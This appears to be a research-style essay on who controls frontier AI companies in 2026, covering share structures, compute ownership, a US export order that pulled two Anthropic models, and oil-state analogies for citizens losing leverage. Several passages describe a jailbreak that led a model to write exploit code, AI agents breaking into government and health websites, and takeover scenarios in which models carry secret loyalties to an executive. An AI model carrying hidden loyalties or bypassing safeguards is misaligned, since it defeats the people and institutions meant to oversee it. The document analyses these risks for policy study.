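The arrangement has one clear advantage for anyone worried about a single executive taking power, because Amodei cannot direct the founders' share alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes a roughly even split of ownership among the seven founders. Amodei owns about 2% of the company, so he needs other founders to back him in a shareholder vote. Directors he did not choose also decide whether he keeps his job.

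### Control of the other leading companies

Founders of technology companies often keep control with special shares. In 2025, 41% of all companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Among technology listings since 1980, companies with several classes of stock outperformed similar companies by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class lagged slightly. This may be because the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can demand such terms. Still, the figures show that shareholders can do well financially without having any control.

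| Company | Who has the deciding votes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, and a trust for most board seats | Two special shares that pay nothing |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | Control over the company's board |
| Alphabet (Google) | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares with ten votes each, giving the two a majority together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Supervoting shares, with about 60% of votes |
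| SpaceX, including its AI division | Elon Musk | Supervoting shares |

The figure for Meta comes from Webull. Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of the company's shares, so his position resembles that of Anthropic's founders, except that he doesn't need six other people to agree. SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI, has no public shareholders of its own, so whoever controls SpaceX controls the division.

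Formal control has failed most visibly at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of its nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its employees. OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 under an agreement with state attorneys general. If OpenAI's structure lowers the price investors will pay at a future listing, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask to modify that agreement.

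The same thing could happen at Anthropic. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most of the staff sided with him, the trust would have the legal right to do so but might have nobody to train the next model. Staff who own tens of millions of dollars of stock would also have a strong reason to prefer whichever outcome kept the share price up.

### Who owns the chips

Shareholders can have votes in an AI company without owning the computers it runs on. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. All three also own shares in Anthropic.

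Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Amazon has committed to invest up to $33 billion in total, some of it conditional on milestones. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which earns the same money as Class A but has no vote except where the law requires one. The chip and cloud companies that invested $26.0 billion during the listing also received Class N stock. Anthropic needs chips and data centers, so some of this money is likely to return to the investors as sales.

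Different parties therefore hold four powers over Anthropic that people tend to lump together. Amazon owns shares and chips but has no vote. The founders have the votes but depend on other companies' data centers. A trustee helps choose most of the directors without owning any stock. The fourth power is deciding what Claude is trained to do, who can use it and what it refuses. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces this power to executives and staff, supervised by the board. The filing states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

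Command matters most in the takeover scenarios, because someone would have to train a secret loyalty into a model, and shareholders cannot do that by voting. An engineer with the right access could do more harm than an investor who owns a tenth of the company. A company's controls on access to training are therefore better evidence of whether it is safe from its own chief executive than its list of shareholders is.

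The other three powers still limit command. Directors can dismiss an executive, a cloud company can refuse to renew a contract, and a government can overrule all of them, as the US government showed in June 2026. But a cloud company may be slow to cut Anthropic off if it depends on Anthropic's payments and its profits rise with Anthropic's value. Augment cites a report that roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from marking up their stakes in Anthropic.

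Meta and SpaceX each have one man who comes much closer to holding all four powers. Musk controls SpaceX, which trains its own models in its own data centers, and no trust chooses most of its directors. Neither company is among the three leaders that Cotra described as staying within a few months of one another, which were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One person's control is therefore weaker at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Meta and SpaceX, which are behind them. At Google, Page and Brin could outvote everyone else if they acted together, and the company owns the chips as well as the models.

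### Spending that few can match

The cost of AI is the strongest evidence that it is becoming more concentrated. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The money from the largest stock market listing in history would cover about half of Amazon's planned spending for the year.

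Anthropic's own obligations are larger still. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for compute and expects the company to need more. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and even with the new money it could cover less than a third of its commitments. But these presumably fall due over several years, and its revenue grew 45% in three months to reach $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A new company without such revenue would struggle to get the same contracts.

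If that growth stopped, the industry could become more concentrated. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. An AI company that has committed to years of compute payments still owes the money when customers leave. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses and could wait for prices to fall, then buy a struggling lab, its models or its unused data centers. The founders' 50.1% might let them vote down a merger, but they would have little choice of buyer if the company could not pay its bills.

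So a crash would not necessarily hurt the owners of AI as a group, since it would ruin some of them and leave the rest with more. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that it could also hurt people who own no AI stock, through their jobs and retirement savings.

### Close competitors and open-weight models

But high spending has not yet given any company a secure lead. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. Customers evidently switch when a competitor's model is better, and an adjusted operating margin of 11% seems too low for a monopolist. If several labs stay this close, much of the gain from AI should go to the people and businesses that use it.

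Open-weight models push prices down further. Using general benchmark scores, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

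A three-month-old model is good enough for most work, so a company that charged far too much for the newest one would lose customers to a free alternative. The delay can matter much more when people are competing. For example, someone who gets a better hacking model six months before everyone else has six months to find flaws that other people's tools miss. Raschka's figure also covers only publicly available models, so a lab's lead is longer if it has a better model it hasn't released.

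The gap could also widen quickly if AI takes over AI research. By the arithmetic behind Cotra's argument, a three-month lead becomes thirty months of progress at today's pace if research speeds up tenfold. Anthropic is trying to cause such a speed-up. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its competitors if it fails. Today's small lag is good evidence that no lab can dictate terms now, but weak evidence about what would happen after a speed-up, because all the measurements so far predate one.

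The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies that could stop publishing them. A developer that takes the lead has less reason to give its best model away, and a government might forbid it to. Amazon, which publishes the best American open-weight model, also spends the most on data centers. It has a reason to give the model away, since people who download a large model still need powerful chips to run it, and many will rent those chips from a cloud company. Free models would take income from Anthropic and OpenAI, but part of it would go to the owners of compute.

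## The US government's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two most capable models for every customer. The founders' voting control over Anthropic did not prevent this. The episode is a good test of the idea that the owners of AI companies would rule, because the government and a leading AI company wanted opposite things and the government got its way, at least for a few weeks.

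### A voluntary review and a compulsory order

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency would identify by testing their hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The legal analysis site Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system unless an existing or new law authorized it.

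On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and had its approval to release it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters story published in Dawn, 2026).

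On a Friday afternoon, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model unless it obtained a license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

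The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban denied foreign spies little that they could not already get elsewhere, though Anthropic ran these tests itself. The worry about Mythos 5 was better founded, because Anthropic considers that model better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts.

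Amazon owns Anthropic stock with almost no voting rights, but the report by Amazon's researchers may have affected Anthropic more in June 2026 than any shareholder's vote.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes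 or assurances had persuaded officials.

### The legal powers, and what they left to the company

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell an individual company that it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department does not publish these letters and has often sent them to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

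The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain a product. Lutnick applied the license requirement to every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

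It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which Lutnick assumed in his letter that it already had. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

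Anthropic could seek a license, negotiate, sue or complain in public. It complained the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon signed a letter supporting it. But it could not keep selling the models to foreigners while it argued, because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A lawsuit might have taken months, about as long as a leading model stays ahead of its competitors, so even a company with a strong legal case had good reason to settle.

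Anthropic kept both models under the order, which restricted foreigners' access. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it stopped the company's American employees from using either model. An order like Lutnick's would therefore not stop a company from keeping its best AI for itself, as in the takeover scenarios, and could widen the gap between the company and outsiders by cutting off their access.

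### OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished rules

The government slowed OpenAI down with a request rather than an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the model to around 20 organizations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a wide release. After more government testing, OpenAI announced that the public would get the model on July 9.

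A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official disputed this, saying no such permission "is required or granted". Critics on both left and right think it is required in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval system, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure how much this mattered, but a company would find it hard to refuse a request from an administration that had just forced a competitor's product off the market.

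The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August and has kept it secret. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had asked for the text and then sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government replied on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

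*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists what a developer would need to know: which abilities bring a model under review, how long the review can last, how officials choose which organizations get early access, and how a company can appeal. De Mooy put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 in August, with no published criteria. She sees no need to hide everything, because the US government has long published the thresholds for controlled encryption and computer hardware while keeping its testing methods classified. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to his own party's national committee and refusing it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the current secrecy the public might not find out if it did.

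### Borretti's argument that the state would take the shares

Fernando Borretti expects governments to go much further than Lutnick did. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* assumes that AI and robots do all work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. In that scenario, the machines run the economy, and the state enforces property rights because it has the weapons. A small group of shareholders does not work, fight or govern, and their wealth consists of legal claims that the state has agreed to honor.

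Borretti argues that in a war for its survival, the state would arrest the owners and take their shares to get their factories and aircraft without a court fight. Production would continue because the same AI systems would do the same jobs. The public would not defend billionaires who had put it out of work, and billionaires such as Sam Altman would have no troops to defend themselves.

Countries that seize property usually become poorer because, Borretti argues, people work and invest less when they expect to lose what they produce. Obedient AI systems would carry on as before, in Borretti's view, so the state would lose little by seizing the companies. Borretti concedes that people might keep productive roles alongside AI, which would still give the state a reason to respect property. Borretti also argues that politicians and generals would not keep power for long. Countries at war would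 hand more and more decisions to AI because people are too slow, until the human leaders were only ceremonial.

The forced withdrawal in June supports Borretti's claim that an AI company's legal rights are worth only as much as the state allows. But if the state seized an AI company in 2026, researchers the company still needs could resign. The threat of resignations will protect owners less as AI takes over the researchers' work. The improvements that make an AI company more valuable could therefore also make its shares less secure.

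Borretti also assumes that the AI would obey whoever legally owned it. If the models were secretly loyal to the chief executive, a board of generals could own all the shares and still not control the AI. Borretti expects the state to deny companies autonomous weapons, but in Forethought's scenarios the military's own weapons run on AI that a company trained. The state's advantage in force is secure only if it can check that AI for secret loyalties.

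### Ant Group and control without seizure

China has already shown how a government can subdue a technology billionaire without taking his shares. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized the country's financial regulators. He also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company about to raise at least $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest stock market listing to date. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the authorities stopped the listing. Regulators then made Ant restructure its business. In 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, reducing his share of the votes from more than half to about 6%. Later that year, regulators fined the company roughly $1 billion.

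Ma remained a billionaire, and Ant's investors kept their shares, though at a much lower value. Anthropic fared far better. Its founders kept their votes, and the company completed a record listing five months after the ban. Its chief executive could also criticize the government openly, whereas Ma disappeared from public view for about three months after his speech.

In both cases the government got what it wanted without expropriating anyone. This counts against the seizure Borretti predicts, at least in peacetime, but also against the idea that owners would rule. A government that can decide what a company sells, and perhaps who runs it, has little need to own it, and the owners can stay rich while obeying the government.

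Ant is an imperfect comparison for AI companies, though. It handled payments and loans, and the Chinese state did not need its software to fight a war. It also faced a one-party government that does not answer to independent courts.

### Whether the government needs the companies

The US government could become too dependent on AI companies to overrule them. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memorandum Trump issued on June 5, a week before the ban, that directed national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. When Lutnick loosened the ban on June 26, Mythos 5 went first to American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials evidently saw a downside to keeping the model from the people who protect power grids and banks.

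So far, however, the government has been able to do without any one supplier. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems at about the same time, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI.

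Competition between the closely matched leading companies therefore limits their owners' political power as well as their prices. The government depends on the industry, but it can play one company off against another. If one company moved far ahead, officials would have no alternative. They might then give in to its owners, or they might nationalize it, since dependence on a single company is a strong reason to want to control it.

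### The White House commitment of September 29

Company leaders and officials also have reasons to share power. On September 29, about 20 executives and investors, including Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had lunch with Trump at the White House, Görgen reports. The "morally binding" commitment encourages each company to control its models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who would report to an independent committee. Zuckerberg said this committee would be the company's own board. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify them. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do.

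Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting to set up their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without the government.

The government treated two kinds of security failure differently. In June, one jailbreak of an Anthropic model led to a ban within three days of the model's release. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into two federal agencies' websites, and Australia's prime minister revealed that another had broken into his country's public health portal. The White House then endorsed self-regulation. The incidents are not strictly comparable, since Mythos 5 has unusual hacking abilities, but without published criteria nobody can tell whether officials applied the same standard. Axios' *AI+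 Government* calls this case-by-case approach a "shadow AI policy".

Large companies can benefit from such a system even if it sometimes hurts them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big companies have read the secret rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the White House lunch, and the next day he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. Few people who will live under the rules have such access. Still, this joint control covers how AI companies release their products, which is far less than ruling the country together, and courts, elections and Congress can still change the arrangement.

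### Limits that company leaders have proposed

Company leaders also asked for limits on their own companies. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. It would let the government block risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

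Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that the leaders mean it. On the night Anthropic had to withdraw its two models, it still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei's plan would also give the government power over training, which Lutnick's order had left to the company. People who wanted to rule without consent would be unlikely to ask for such oversight. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting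 to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so the delay is useful mainly as evidence of Anthropic's motives and adds little safety.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping the rules that govern it for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). A company with billions in revenue can afford outside testing and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. A waiting period for every company would slow them all down but leave the leaders in front.

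The best evidence for Sacks's view is an earlier bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would almost certainly not have met that standard. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

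But Sacks speaks for an administration that can already restrict a model with a private letter and review others under secret rules. A law with published criteria would limit officials' discretion as well as the companies' freedom, so the White House has its own reasons to oppose one. Amodei's November plan is also harder to dismiss as self-serving than the October bill, because it would let the government stop a company before it finishes training a model.

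## Oil states, where rulers do not depend on taxpayers

A government that can overrule AI companies protects its citizens only if it has reasons to care what they want. Elections are one reason, and another is that governments have always needed ordinary people to pay taxes, do the country's work and fight its wars. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and AI systems did most of the work, a government could stop serving its citizens without a coup. No government is in that position yet, but those that depend on oil revenue come closest.

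### How citizens could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen. People influence a government openly when they vote or protest, but they also influence it in a way they rarely notice, because it cannot function without their cooperation. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers built public schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education even as dictatorships, and this helped turn both into democracies about two generations later.

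AI could gradually remove a government's need for its people. As companies replaced workers, tax revenue would come from AI profits instead of wages, and the government would gain less from educating people. AI would then take over much of the policing and soldiering, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order and making protests easier to predict and prevent. AI systems would also draft and interpret laws, until citizens could not follow them without AI help. Each change would be easy to justify, since an army that insists on human soldiers might lose to one that does not, and an automated tax office may be cheaper and less corrupt. Crime could fall and public services improve. People would still vote, but the government would lose little by ignoring them.

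*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) takes its title from the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after people because people earn them money or can threaten their power. In their example, parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that will never collect taxes on the pupils' wages has no financial reason to pay for the school.

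Oil states also offer a way to tell whether this is happening, which is to compare the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies with the share that comes from oil. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. So even if AI companies had paid all corporate tax that year, the average rich country would have depended on them much less than Norway depends on oil.

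The two accounts disagree about who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect that people would still run the dominant companies and states, at least for a while, so the owners of AI would be among the winners. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose too. As in Patel's scenario of firms competing for growth, competition would push owners to hand decisions to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

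Drago and Laine also want different remedies from Kulveit and colleagues. They want to spread AI tools that keep ordinary people economically useful, because they doubt that good institutions would last once people were useless to the state. In their example from ancient warfare, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron later allowed states to arm much of the population, and inequality fell. Kulveit and colleagues consider taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI may decide, but they see such limits mostly as stopgaps, since a country that gives up the benefits of AI could fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

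*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is weak because voters would still have power for years and could interrupt the process. But they would have to notice the danger while their incomes were rising, and act before the government stopped needing them.

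### Oil and the survival of autocracies

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government lives mainly on income from a natural resource. In theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, so fewer people demand a say in how the country is run. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies last. Other minerals do not consistently have this effect.

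Ross studied 104 countries that were autocracies in 1960 or when they later became independent. By 2008, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy. An analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy. *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024) found that a giant oil or gas discovery reduced an autocrat's risk of overthrow by 30–50% and more than doubled his remaining time in power.

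Most of this evidence is correlational and does not show that low taxes keep people quiet. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia tested that more directly. Villagers in a "taxation" group monitored public officials more closely afterward, but those in a "windfall" group did not. Surveys in 15 African countries are consistent with this result. As resource income rose, people thought the government enforced taxes less strictly, and they were less interested in democracy. Monitoring local officials is very different from confronting a dictator, but the experiment supports the idea that people watch money more closely when they have paid it in themselves.

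Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it strengthens rich democracies and damages poor ones. Local studies more consistently find that windfalls help elected officials stay in office. In Brazil, towns that received more money from the federal government had more corruption and less-educated candidates for mayor.

### Whether oil is really the cause

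Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and any of them might explain why it is not a democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this problem by comparing countries with their own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected and at most eight had suffered.

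*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo's finding holds for most of history but not for recent decades. No country produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced more than $100 worth per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above that threshold became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as countries below it. After 1980, countries below it were more than twice as likely to become democracies as countries above it, and five times as likely when the threshold was set at $500.

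Andersen and Ross also criticize the count of 45 countries out of 53. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil became much more so. Counting only oil states is like judging a drug by how many patients recovered after taking it, without asking how many would have recovered anyway.

They attribute the change to governments taking control of oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse contracts. Rulers could then use the profits to fund patronage and cut taxes.

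Ross co-wrote this reply to Haber and Menaldo, so his review is not neutral. But a separate team led by Joseph Wright also found that oil wealth hindered democratic transitions between 1980 and 2007, though not between 1947 and 1979. Wright's team found that an important part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become a democracy.

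Studies may also disagree because some measure a country's oil income and others measure recent changes in it. Decades of high income can pay for a large network of supporters, but a few good years may not be enough to keep a dictator in power, which would explain why studies of short-term changes tend to find no effect.

The link between oil and bad government probably doesn't arise because bad governments pump more oil. The evidence suggests they pump less, since investors avoid unstable countries and explore less there. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, published by the Center for Global Development, provides another test of the link. It covers 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production to twenty years after it. The timing of a peak depends partly on geology and is hard to predict, so governments could not easily prepare for it. As production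 fell, they became more accountable to their citizens.

Oil has probably helped existing autocracies survive since about 1980, but there is no general law that it destroys democracy. Researchers have defined oil wealth in dozens of ways, so it is easy to choose one that gives the desired result. Oil also makes some countries richer, which may help democracy and offset part of the harm.

Oil did little to entrench autocrats while companies kept the profits, which may be the most useful finding for AI. A government that leaves AI profits with the companies still needs other taxpayers. If it seizes the companies, as Borretti predicts, it could pay its soldiers and supporters without taxing the public. However, the oil companies of the 1960s were mostly foreign, whereas the leading American AI companies can lobby their own government. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*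 (2026) warns that their heavy investment gives them more reason to try to capture their regulators. Leaving the money with the companies could therefore protect citizens from a government that doesn't need their taxes, but expose them to very influential owners.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, under Sultan Qaboos, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, under Teodoro Obiang, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

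Neither country was a democracy before the oil money came, so democratic traditions cannot explain the difference. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers spend oil money on the public to stay in power when they fear a revolt, and keep it when they feel secure. Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of Oman, which gave him good reason to spend it on the public.

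Norway is the standard example of a country that avoided the resource curse. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. The government saved much of the oil money in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person.

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of countries that had none, chosen to resemble it before the shock. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but countries that were already very democratic suffered no such harm. Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits Norway and makes sense, since voters who can already dismiss a government can punish it for stealing the oil money.

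So institutions that existed before the oil money seem to explain why Norwegians kept control of their government, but not why Omanis did so much better than Equatorial Guineans. Many Omanis became much healthier and richer but still could not remove their sultan. Whether they won depends on whether winning means well-being or control over decisions.

People in an AI-driven economy might not even have the leverage that Omanis had. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts easy to detect and defeat. A ruler who had no revolt to fear could behave like Obiang, or be generous for a while and then stop.

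Norway is also a less reassuring precedent than it seems. It has shown that a strong democracy can handle a large windfall, but about 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the government still needs people to teach, nurse and defend the country. Nobody knows whether a strong democracy could handle such a windfall if its government needed no workers, soldiers or income tax.

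### How AI differs from oil

Two differences make AI more dangerous than oil. Oil can only pay for soldiers, whereas AI could replace them. Oil also runs out, which is partly why Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries. Drago and Laine link this effort to the country's attempts to reform its treatment of women. AI would not run out as oil does, so depletion would not force a government to depend on its taxpayers again.

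Another difference makes AI less dangerous. An oil state can sell all its oil abroad and get rich even if its own people are poor. AI companies sell much of their product to businesses in their own country, many of which serve ordinary customers. For now, mass poverty would reduce AI companies' revenue, even if that revenue is eventually supposed to make those customers unnecessary.

Oil also makes a government rich because it sells for far more than it costs to extract, a difference economists call a rent. Close competitors and open-weight models currently limit the rents that AI companies can earn. If that continues, a government will have no single source of large rents and will need to tax a wide range of activities, though these might still involve few workers.

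Most of Ross's evidence also concerns governments that were autocratic to begin with, so it applies better to China than to the United States. It most directly suggests that AI revenue could help existing autocracies last longer. Claiming that AI would turn rich democracies into autocracies is a bigger step, since the evidence from oil mostly suggests that strong democracies survive. Anyone who expects AI to bring them down has to rely on the argument that AI, unlike oil, replaces people.

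### Owners who want customers

Some owners might want the public to have money even if the government did not care. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which AI wipes out skilled jobs and a few "oligarchs" own the best production methods and control policy. People buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities and adding luxuries only when they can afford them. Without skilled workers' salaries, only the oligarchs can buy luxuries, and they are too few to support mass production.

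The oligarchs can tax their own profits and give everyone a basic income. If workers earn a wage *w*, each good has a price *p* and costs *c* to make, and the tax rate on profits is *t*, then the number of goods that each worker can afford is

*w* / (*p* − *t*(*p* − *c*)).

Suppose the wage is $100 and each good costs 50 cents to make and sells for $1. With no tax, workers buy 100 goods. A tax of one-third funds a basic income of $20, so they buy 120. The owner who makes the 120th good has no customers without the tax and so wants exactly that rate, while the owner who makes the 50th good sells to everyone either way and wants no tax.

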